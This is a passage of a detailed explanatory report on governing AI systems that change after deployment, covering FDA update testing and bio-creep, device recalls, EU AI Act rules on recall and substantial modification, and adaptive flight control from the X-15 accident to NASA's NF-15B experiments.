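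A 10-point margin is also generous for a test with 41% sensitivity. A version that lost the full 10 points would find about 26 of the 83 cases instead of 34, almost a quarter fewer. However, the plan also required version 2 to meet the original device's endpoints, with sensitivity shown to be above 30% and specificity above 80%. If sensitivity is tested on all 83 cases at the usual 5% significance level, a version has to find at least 33 of them, only one fewer than version 1 found.

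### The same patients again

Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison much more precise. If the researchers had tested each version on a separate group of this size, the margin of error for the difference in sensitivity would have been about 15 points, too large to establish non-inferiority within 10 points. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also argue that comparing versions on known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision, and that patients benefit sooner.

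However, the test provides little evidence about new conditions. The 300 patients came from two US centres and were drawn from a collection dating from 2005 to 2018. The manufacturer trained the new component on the same development group it had used for version 1, so the update did not adapt Fibresolve to more recent patients either. Version 2 has roughly the same validated conditions as version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not an independent external validation.

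Reusing one test set can also make the results misleading. Even if developers never train on the test cases, they see which versions do well on them and may choose later designs accordingly. After enough rounds, a good score may show only that the design suits those 300 people. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this and how they will replace older data so that the results represent current patients.

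The fallback also has a narrow purpose, which is to keep the service running when a measurement is missing. Of the 300 patients, 29 had no lung capacity measurement and went to version 1, which found five of the eight cases among them. The fallback does not protect against an unfamiliar scanner, because the missing-data check would not detect it and version 1 would receive the same unfamiliar images.

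### How small losses add up

An update that passes a non-inferiority test may still be slightly worse than the version it replaces. If the manufacturer compares each update only with the previous version, these losses can accumulate. Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug in a series can be acceptable compared with the one before it, even though the last is much worse than the first.

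Let $s_0$ be the sensitivity of the original version, $s_n$ the sensitivity after $n$ updates and $m$ the margin. Comparing each version with the last guarantees only that

$$s_n \ge s_{n-1}-m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s_n \ge s_0-nm.$$

If each update is compared only with the previous version, a margin of 10 points could in the worst case let five updates take a device from 90% to 40%. Comparing every update with the original guarantees $s_n \ge s_0-m$, so the device could not fall below 80% however many updates there were.

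The worst case is very unlikely, because a version that has really lost 10 points passes such a test only about 5% of the time. Smaller losses are a more realistic danger. Suppose each update loses 5 points and the test measures the difference with a standard error of 2 points. Each update then has an 80% chance of passing when compared with the previous version. If each test uses new patients, the chance that five updates in a row pass is about one in three, and the total loss would then be 25 points. If updates were compared with the original version instead, the second would already be 10 points down and would have only a 5% chance of passing.

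Requiring some improvement in each update does not solve the problem. The policies that Feng and colleagues studied required each update to be better on at least one measure and non-inferior on the others, with a margin of 5 points. They simulated a manufacturer whose updates each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two measures switching places each time. If both measures start at 80%, a figure invented for illustration, the first four updates change them as follows:

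| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.00% | 80.00% |
| 1 | 77.50% | 81.25% |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| 3 | 76.25% | 80.00% |
| 4 | 77.50% | 77.50% |

Each update improves something, but every two updates lower both measures by a net 1.25 points. When the simulated regulator compared each version only with the one before it, the final version was significantly worse than the original on both measures. A manufacturer could cause this without bad intentions, for instance by gradually making its product cheaper or simpler.

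### Choosing what to compare with

A fixed reference also has a weakness, which appears once a device has improved. Suppose updates have raised a device's sensitivity from 70% to 90%, and the margin is 10 points. The next table gives the lowest sensitivity each rule would then allow, ignoring errors in the tests.

| Each update must be within 10 points of | After one more update | After five more updates |
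|---|---|---|
| The last version | 80% | 40% |
| The original version | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 80% | 60% |
| Every version approved so far | 80% | 80% |

Comparing each update only with the original would let the manufacturer lose 30 points in a single update. Feng and colleagues found the same weakness in a second simulation, in which the proposed models first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The rule that compared models only with the original did worst of those they tested, with results similar to approving everything.

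The FDA's 2024 advice to test each update against both the original and the previous version avoids the sudden drop. If an update has to pass both comparisons, the device can still lose its gains gradually, but its performance cannot fall much below its original level.

Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far. They also address the risk that repeated testing will let a harmful update through. If a manufacturer submits 20 harmful updates and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. One of their policies therefore gives the manufacturer a limited budget for errors. Each test uses part of the budget, and the manufacturer gets that part back after a set period. A second policy also increases the budget for later tests after a clear improvement.

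In the simulations, both policies controlled the decline without greatly reducing approvals of good updates. But when the proposed models alternated between improving and declining, comparing each one with the last version gave the best average performance, because it used a less demanding statistical test. A regulator who is too strict about small losses may therefore delay patients' access to a better model.

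The device the FDA uses for comparison can also change. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has changed under a PCCP, the comparison must use the version from before those changes, which prevents planned updates from lowering the standard for the next device. But once the FDA has cleared the updated version in a later submission, manufacturers can use that version as the reference. Small losses could therefore still accumulate across submissions, though the FDA has a chance to notice them each time.

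### When the population changes too

Feng and colleagues designed their policies for a population that stays the same. A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the statistical guarantee holds only under that condition. Feng and colleagues write that if the ranking of the models changes often, it becomes hard even to define a bad approval. An update that looks like a mistake this month may be the best choice next month.

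When conditions change, a non-inferiority test can also miss a decline that affects both the original model and its update. Suppose the original found 90% of cases at validation but finds only 60% in a hospital's current patients. In a large enough test on those patients, an update that finds 58% would be non-inferior at a 10-point margin, although neither version is fit for use. An absolute minimum, like Fibresolve's 30% and 80%, would catch this if the manufacturer applied it to current patients.

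Testing on old data can lead to the opposite mistake, rejecting a useful update. An update that finds 85% of cases in the new patients but 78% in the original ones would fail on the old data, where the original version finds 90%. The hospital would then be left with a model that finds only 60% of cases in the new patients. When a device has left its validated conditions, it is therefore probably necessary to keep the original version as a reference and also change the test patients. How much the old patients should count depends, as in the AEGIS brain-tumour trial, on whether the device will be used on such patients again.

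### When an update counts as a recall

A manufacturer may use the same retraining to improve a sound device or to correct a faulty one, and the law treats the two differently. The FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) bases the distinction mainly on whether the device already on the market violates the law, which is a requirement in the FDA's definition of a recall. The guidance defines an enhancement as a "change or improvement to a non-violative device" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, 2014). The FDA adds that a new design does not necessarily mean the manufacturer should recall the existing one.

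Suppose a device's label gives a sensitivity of 85%. If the device still performs that well and retraining raises its sensitivity to 88%, the update looks like an enhancement. If sensitivity in hospitals has fallen to 70%, the label may now be misleading. A misleading label is a violation, so an update that restores 85% could be a recall. The manufacturer might have made the same technical change in both cases, and its PCCP might cover both. The PCCP determines whether the manufacturer needs a new submission, but apparently not whether the old version was in violation.

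This gives manufacturers a reason to describe corrections as improvements. It also means nobody can tell from the number of recalls how often devices needed correcting.

### What the recall figures can show

There is little evidence yet on whether PCCPs make devices safer. Carvalho and colleagues found that 15 of the 1,016 AI-enabled devices with FDA authorisation at the end of 2024 (about 1.5%) had a PCCP. Across all kinds of medical device, 53 had one. These counts predate the August 2025 guidance, so the number has probably grown, but 15 devices are far too few for a useful comparison of recall rates.

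Two studies have examined recalls of AI devices in general. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 recalls, and delays or loss of function led to 44. Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

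*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, after a median of 458 days.

The early timing suggests that many of these faults were present at launch or appeared as soon as ordinary hospitals began using the device, rather than developing gradually. But gradual faults are harder to notice, so the records would include fewer of them even if they were common.

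Better testing before launch might prevent some early recalls. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty. Ren and colleagues found weaker evidence. They estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher recall rate than those with published studies, but the 95% interval runs from 16% lower to about 3.5 times as high. They also estimated that devices with reports of incorrect use had a recall rate 3.3 times as high as those without. This result is more relevant to devices used outside their validated conditions, but its interval also extends just far enough to include no difference.

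Recall counts are a poor measure of harm because a fault that nobody encountered counts the same as one that delayed hundreds of diagnoses. Some recalls of AI devices have nothing to do with the model. Lee and colleagues list 14 for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical ones. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. These companies may also have more customers to discover faults and larger departments to report them, so a high recall count could partly reflect good monitoring.

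Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. If PCCPs become common, manufacturers may send hospitals more corrections through such updates, and the number of recalls could fall even if the devices make mistakes just as often.

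## EU law: when a system must be withdrawn and when it may change

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, treats repair and recall as alternatives, whereas under US law repairing a faulty product with a software update may count as a recall. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 3* defines a recall as any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations that have it, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal aims to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market.

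Suppose a company has delivered a hiring tool to 40 employers and has orders from ten more. Under the Act, a withdrawal stops the ten deliveries, but the 40 employers can keep using the tool. Taking it away from them is a recall, though most people would call it a withdrawal.

The Act calls the maker of a system its provider and an organisation that uses it a deployer. Most of the duties to correct or reassess a system apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, education or law enforcement (Annex III of the Act). Others, including many medical devices, are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an independent assessment under EU product law (Annex I). Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and very little of the Act applies to them directly, so most of a robotaxi company's duties come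 from other laws.

### Correct, withdraw, disable or recall

If a provider has reason to think that its high-risk system does not conform to the Act, *Article 20* requires it to immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate", and to inform its distributors and deployers. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

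The article does not rank the four options. Its only limit on how long a faulty system may run while the provider repairs it is the word "immediately". A six-month repair presumably calls for different interim measures than a one-day repair, but the provider is the first to decide which measures are needed.

The duty depends on whether the system conforms, which is not quite the same as whether it has left its validated conditions. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider has specified. An employer that uses a tool meant for ranking shop assistants to rank engineers has gone outside that purpose, but the tool may still conform. If the people applying for shop jobs change and the tool becomes much less accurate, it could stop conforming even though nobody has altered it. A hospital in Michigan's position in 2020 would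 be closer to this second case.

Under Article 26, deployers must also suspend a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk.

National market surveillance authorities, the agencies that enforce product rules, can override the provider's choice. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must order the provider or another responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the Act, so it can apply to a system whose assessment was sound but whose surroundings have changed.

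Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation amending the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can withdraw or recall these systems after notifying the national authority concerned. It can act on its own initiative or at the request of a national authority that suspects a breach. However, it has up to four months to tell that authority whether it will act, which is a long time if a system is causing harm.

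### Recalling a general-purpose model

Article 93 gives the Commission a separate power over general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. It can request that a provider meet its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. A provider that does not comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 does not mention rolling back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, but this could presumably count as a way of reducing the risk.

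A recall works well for a model that runs only on its provider's servers. If people have downloaded the model's weights, the provider can stop distributing them but has no practical way to disable the copies. Withdrawing a model also affects every product built on it. For example, the vendor of a hiring tool that uses the model would have to switch to another one, and that switch could require a new assessment.

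### What applies today

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The definitions and the authorities' powers already apply, but most of the duties do not yet.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Authorities' powers over risky systems (Article 79) and the Commission's power over general-purpose models (Article 93) | August 2, 2026 |
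| New assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43) | August 2, 2026, with little effect until the high-risk requirements apply |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, including the duties in Articles 15, 20 and 26 | December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses; August 2, 2028 for Annex I products |
| New Product Liability Directive | December 9, 2026 |

A provider whose hiring tool is deteriorating in December 2026 therefore has no duty under Article 20 to correct or recall it.

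If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the high-risk rules start to apply, it can generally go on selling that system without meeting them until it makes a significant change to the design. This exemption is meant to spare existing products a sudden new burden, but it also gives providers a reason to leave an ageing model alone even as it deteriorates, because retraining it to fit new conditions may mean having to meet the full requirements.

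### When a change makes a new system

The Act uses the term substantial modification for a change that turns an assessed high-risk system into a new one. Let $U$ mean that the provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Let $C$ mean that the change affects the system's compliance with those requirements, and $P$ that it alters the intended purpose. A change made after the system goes on sale or into use is then substantial if

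$$U \wedge (C \vee P).$$

The system must then go through a new assessment, even if only its current deployer will use it. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

Because $U$ has to hold in every case, planning matters a great deal. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 adds an explicit exception: changes to the system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The recital adds that the initial assessment must have covered them. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, but for most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It can therefore write the plan, approve it and later decide whether an update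 falls within it.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that providers can choose a broad initial assessment, which costs more at the start but leaves more room for later updates. It also warns that reading "substantial" too widely would discourage providers from improving their systems. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the paper's series. When a change does require a new assessment, the Commission's general guide to product rules lets the manufacturer reuse tests and documents for whatever the change did not affect.

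A change in the world is not a modification, because the definition requires a change to the system. If a new disease makes a diagnostic model unreliable, the provider may have to correct or disable the model under Article 20, but the question of a new assessment arises only when the provider repairs it. If retraining for the new disease was not in the original plan and affects compliance, the provider has to stop or restrict the old model and then have the retrained model assessed before it can return to use.

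### A scheduled retraining

CERRE describes an employer that retrains its hiring tool on the last twelve months of applications, which may shift accuracy between demographic groups. If the documentation provides for annual retraining on the same kind of data and sets a minimum accuracy and a maximum gap between groups, an update within those limits is not a substantial modification. If the documentation doesn't cover retraining, how the update is classified depends on whether the shift affects compliance, and CERRE wants the Commission to provide clearer criteria for deciding that.

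Even a planned update to one system can make another less reliable. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second system uses the first one's score to set its alarm thresholds. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But its scores no longer mean what they did when the second system was validated, so the second system's alarms may get worse. Neither system, considered on its own, has undergone a substantial modification.

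Small updates can also add up, as they can under the FDA's plans. The definition refers to the initial assessment, which suggests that a provider should compare each version with the one it originally assessed, not just with the previous one, though this is not explicit in the Act. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but notes that this would add to providers' costs.

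### A model that learns from its users

The exception in Article 43 fits this case best, but the meaning of "pre-determined" is unclear for changes that depend on users. A provider cannot list the parameter values that a model will have after a year of feedback. CERRE reads the exception as allowing learning within limits the provider set in its risk assessment. This seems the only workable reading, because the exception would cover almost nothing if providers had to predict each change.

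Someone also has to keep measuring the model. Suppose the documented minimum accuracy is 80% and the model updates itself every week, but reliable outcomes take three months to arrive. The model could update itself a dozen more times before anyone learns that its accuracy had fallen to 75%. The provider could then restore the last version known to have stayed within the limits. The original assessment still covers that version, so a rollback avoids a new assessment. However, it may not solve the problem if applicants or patients have changed too.

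Under Article 15, if a high-risk system continues to learn, its provider must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. For example, a hiring tool may shortlist 20 of 100 applicants, and recruiters invite people only from the shortlist. The tool underrates career changers and shortlists only two of the 30 who applied. At least 28 career changers then enter the new training data as "not invited", whatever their ability. If the tool treats those records as evidence of unsuitability, it will learn to underrate career changers even more. Its accuracy, measured against recruiters' choices, may appear to improve.

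### An agent that gains memory or tools

An AI agent uses a model to plan tasks and carry them out through tools such as email and databases. Suppose a recruiting agent's model weights never change, but over a year it stores thousands of notes on what recruiters liked, and the employer then connects it to email so that it can reject applicants by itself. The Act has at least three possible readings in this case.

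The Act regulates whole systems, and its definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment" but not weights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) counts accumulated memory as a form of this adaptiveness, along with in-context learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to examples in its input. On the narrowest reading, the system would still count as unchanged, because its weights are the same and its notes are just more input, like another blood test result given to a sepsis model.

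Under a second interpretation, the growing memory counts as learning. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could include an agent that acts differently because of its notes. The provider could then rely on the exception if it had determined and assessed the effects of memory beforehand. In practice, it would have to test the agent with both an empty memory and a full year of notes.

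The broadest reading counts any unplanned change in what the whole system can do as a modification, if that change affects compliance. CERRE says that external tools, new data sources and revised instructions to the model may alter a system's risks. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 similarly treat connected and agentic systems as a whole, though for deciding whether they are high-risk rather than whether they have been modified.

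The second reading seems to fit the memory, which grows through ordinary use, and the third seems to fit the email tool, which somebody decided to add. Sending rejections automatically also removes a chance for a recruiter to catch a mistake, and the Act requires human oversight. If the employer added the tool on its own and the change is substantial, the employer becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

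When CERRE published its analysis in June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidance on substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues take a stricter view of some agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, so a new assessment would not help.

A general-purpose assistant, by contrast, usually has no initial high-risk assessment to compare with. It might begin ranking job candidates as one step in a larger task, even though nobody deployed it for hiring. CERRE considers the Act's rule on changed purposes poorly suited to this, because the rule is written for cases where somebody chose the new purpose.

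### Medical devices: a second test and a proposed reform

An AI medical device that needs an independent assessment generally has to satisfy both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own test for whether an update is a "significant change". If a manufacturer lists a retraining in its AI Act documentation, the retraining is not a substantial modification under that Act, but it could still need approval as a significant change to the device. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026), the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell static models, as they have in the United States.

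Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, note that when a manufacturer builds a device on another company's general-purpose model, the device can start to behave differently when that company retrains the model. They recommend assigning responsibility for monitoring and documentation in the contract.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of the device rules that includes predetermined change control plans like the FDA's. The proposal was still going through the European Parliament in late August 2026.

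The Commission also wanted to stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. Parliament and the member states did not adopt this in the Digital Omnibus. Instead, the Commission may limit specific duties where device law gives at least equal protection, and it has until August 2, 2027 to specify them. It may limit duties in Articles 15 and 20, among others, but not those in Article 43. Device manufacturers could therefore avoid a second duty to correct or recall, but would still face two tests for every modification.

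Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but object that they cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it submits its application. They argue that manufacturers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate changes at that stage. They also note that in the United States a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

The objection is strongest against plans that list specific changes. A plan could instead specify a procedure, such as retraining whenever the device finds fewer than 80% of cases among recent patients, and releasing the new version only if it passes a test on those patients. This would work for a new scanner or treatment that the plan didn't name, but not if the new conditions changed what counts as a correct diagnosis, as with sepsis caused by the coronavirus. It also doesn't suit one of Freyer and colleagues'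 examples, an agent that consults a medical database as others update it, because that agent can change without any release to test.

Leaving unforeseen changes outside the plan can also be defended, since nobody has yet designed tests for them. However, this causes a delay during which patients depend on the old version. Freyer and colleagues ask the Commission to define what evidence and monitoring such changes need and when they should lead to a reassessment. In a sudden crisis, that guidance would help manufacturers more than a longer list of planned updates.

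### Liability for learning and for missing updates

The AI Act sets obligations for providers, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers compensation for people injured by defective products. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

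When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. A manufacturer therefore cannot blame only the users for dangerous behaviour that a system learned from them. The court must also consider any recall. This is reasonable because a recall is often evidence of a defect, but it may make some manufacturers slower to start one.

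Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, including a software update, a substantial modification, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Suppose a manufacturer sells a diagnostic device in 2027 and learns in 2029 that the device misses a new form of a disease. If the manufacturer could have supplied a necessary safety update but did not, it cannot rely on the device having worked well in 2027. If it supplied the update but the hospital did not install it, the missing update was probably outside the manufacturer's control.

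The Directive does not itself oblige anyone to issue updates, and a product is not defective merely because a better version exists. A manufacturer can still argue that scientific knowledge at the time, including while it controlled the product, was not enough to reveal the defect. This defence, which member states may restrict, could matter for drift that no available monitor could have detected.

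A substantial modification also starts a new ten-year period for bringing claims. The Directive's preamble applies this to changes from continuous learning, and counts the period from when the modification actually happens. A court might find that date very hard to determine for a model that changes a little every day.

The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data, but not discrimination alone. A patient harmed by an outdated diagnostic device may therefore have a claim, while a job applicant wrongly rejected by a drifting hiring tool generally has none. The AI Act's duty to correct that tool will not apply for another year.

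## Adaptive flight control: a fatal flight and a damaged-aircraft experiment

A robotaxi in trouble can usually stop, which is the idea behind the minimal risk condition. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent and needs working controls until it lands, so its designers have to decide beforehand what the control system will do if the aircraft stops behaving as they expected.

A typical flight controller compares the aircraft's rotation with the rotation the pilot has asked for, multiplies the difference by a number called the gain, and moves the control surfaces accordingly. A fixed gain suits some conditions better than others, because a small tail movement that turns the aircraft sharply in thick air does very little in thin air. An adaptive controller changes its own gains in flight as the aircraft's behaviour changes. This is an early form of learning during operation, and the US government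 was testing it on aircraft in the 1950s.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

The X-15 was a rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air, before re-entering the atmosphere at several times the speed of sound. One of the three X-15s, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

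The best gain depends on how effective the control surfaces are. In simplified form, let $K$ be the gain and $L$ the effectiveness of the surfaces. If the product $KL$ exceeds some critical value $c$, each correction overshoots and the controls start to oscillate. The highest usable gain is therefore

$$K = \frac{c}{L}.$$

If the surfaces become ten times as effective during re-entry, the gain has to fall to a tenth of its former value.

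The MH-96 did not measure $L$. As NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains, it raised the gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability and then tried to hold it there. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the rule as

$$y = |\text{filtered control signal}| - k_{\text{set}}.$$

The filter passes only the frequencies where the designers expected instability, and $k_{\text{set}}$ is the amount of oscillation they would accept. The controller lowered the gain when $y$ was positive and raised it when $y$ was negative.

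This worked well on most flights. Pilots rated the X-15-3 about the same as the two fixed-gain aircraft in thick air and better during re-entry, when it damped oscillations earlier. Its handling did not noticeably change when engineers coated one side of the tail with half an inch of experimental heat-shield material. In a simulator, pilots could fly modified versions of the X-15 that were impossible to control without the system.

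However, the rule treats oscillation as a sign that the gain is too high, and Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* describes two ways this sign can be wrong. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements can contain the same frequencies as an oscillation, which makes the controller lower the gain unnecessarily. Large, slow commands can push the electronics to their limits and hide a real oscillation, so the gain stays too high or keeps rising. Both errors occurred on the X-15-3's last flight.

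The system also compensated well for its own faults, which made them hard to notice. Ten electronic faults occurred in 65 flights, and pilots noticed only one.

### The flight of November 15, 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timed account of the flight. Major Michael Adams launched at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The programme's managers had not required environmental tests for experimental equipment they did not consider critical to flight.

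The electrical noise repeatedly lowered the MH-96's gain. This would have mattered little in the atmosphere, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the gain to control the small rockets that turn the aircraft in very thin air. Because a high gain normally meant that the air was thin, the system armed the rockets when the average gain rose above 90% of its maximum and disarmed them when the average fell below 60%. The noise held the gain down, so the automatic rockets were off for most of the time that Adams needed them.

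Nothing in the cockpit showed this. Thompson and Welsh add that each time Adams was due to perform a planned manoeuvre, the rockets had just come back on, so the aircraft responded as he expected.

Meanwhile the nose was drifting to the right. At 10:33:05, Adams switched to a separate stick that controlled the rockets manually. He had earlier put his main attitude instrument into a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and he seems to have read it as if it were in its normal mode. His corrections turned the aircraft further off course. It was flying sideways by the time it had descended to about 240,000 feet, and it entered a spin at around five times the speed of sound.

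During the spin, Adams's large commands and the fast rotation hid the signals that would normally have lowered the gain, so it rose to its maximum. About ten seconds into the spin, a safety circuit made matters worse by cutting off the yaw damping, again without warning Adams. The circuit did this because its designers had assumed that a yaw rate above 20 degrees per second meant a gyroscope had failed.

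The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, through some combination of Adams's efforts and its natural stability, and went into an upside-down dive. The pitch gain did not come down as the air got thicker. Seven seconds later, the tail surfaces began to swing through 20 degrees at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, with each full cycle taking about 1.5 seconds. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started, and Adams was killed.

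### How much of the crash was due to adaptation?

Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to loads from the oscillation, which the MH-96 produced. They note that the system was already known to oscillate near maximum gain. But they conclude that the electrical disturbance set off the accident and that ground control could very likely have prevented it by aborting the mission. The controllers kept telling Adams that he was looking "real good", although they had seen erratic data from the aircraft and he had reported warning lights and the loss of his pitch and roll dampers.

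Adams apparently also forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. His workload was extremely high at the time. The original accident board speculated that he was prone to spatial disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this affected his flying during the climb or the experiments.

Thompson and Welsh argue that the adaptive concept was not solely to blame for the crash. Faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented this loss of control. They still hold the adaptive system partly responsible, because it was supposed to work despite such practical limits. This seems fair, since a fixed-gain aircraft could also have lost its heading after an electrical fault, but it would not have raised its own gain during the spin.

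The accident record cannot show whether the X-15-3 was more dangerous than the other two aircraft. The X-15-3 made 65 of the 199 flights, so if every flight had been equally risky, the programme's one fatal accident had a 33% chance of happening to it. Pilots also preferred it for flights out of the atmosphere, so it may have flown more of the riskier missions.

Dydek and colleagues tried to find out whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They built a computer model of the X-15 and the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the tail surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path and entered a spin, and its gain began to oscillate. They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that adjusts several parameters and takes account of the limits of the actuators. If $e$ is the total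 error and $e_\Delta$ is the part that arises because an actuator has reached its limit, the new controller learns only from

$$e_u = e - e_\Delta.$$

It therefore does not adjust its gains in response to an error that no change of gain could correct. In the simulation, it recovered from the fault and completed the flight.

This is good evidence that later theory solved a real weakness in the MH-96. But the simulation does not support the further claim by Dydek and colleagues that with modern controllers, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe. The aircraft model has an engine, tail surfaces and a rudder, but no control rockets, and the rockets' silent shutdown is central to NASA's account. An automatic controller replaces the pilot, so the simulation cannot reproduce a pilot misreading an instrument. The 80% loss is also an assumption. The proof of stability applies to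 the kinds of fault the designers put into their equations, and the real flight involved others.

### A neural network on a damaged F-15

In 2006, NASA tested a newer kind of adaptive control on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The aim was to help a pilot keep control after a failure or damage without the system having to identify what had broken. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes how it worked.

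A reference model first converted the pilot's stick movements into the response that a well-behaved aircraft would give. The main controller then used simplified equations of motion to calculate how to move the control surfaces to get that response. If the aircraft did something else, a neural network added a correction. There was one network each for pitch, roll and yaw, and each was simply a weighted sum of its inputs. For a single weight $w$, with input $b$ and error $e$, the learning rule was essentially

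$$\dot w = -G\left(e\,b + \lambda |e| w\right).$$

$G$ sets the speed of learning. The first term changes the weight to reduce the error, and the second, with strength $\lambda$, pulls the weight towards zero so that it does not grow without limit. The system updated its weights 80 times a second.

The engineers restricted this learning in two ways. They capped the size of each weight, and they stopped the networks from adapting to errors inside a "dead zone". Without a dead zone, the networks would have kept adapting to trivial errors. The engineers set its size by simulating moderately aggressive manoeuvres in an undamaged aircraft and adding 20% to the errors they saw.

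For the main test, the engineers froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. Pulling the stick back then produced only half the normal pitching force and made the aircraft roll as well. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). With no failure, both gave a 2 for precise tracking. With the stabilator frozen, they gave these ratings:

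| Stabilator position | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its normal setting | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees off | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

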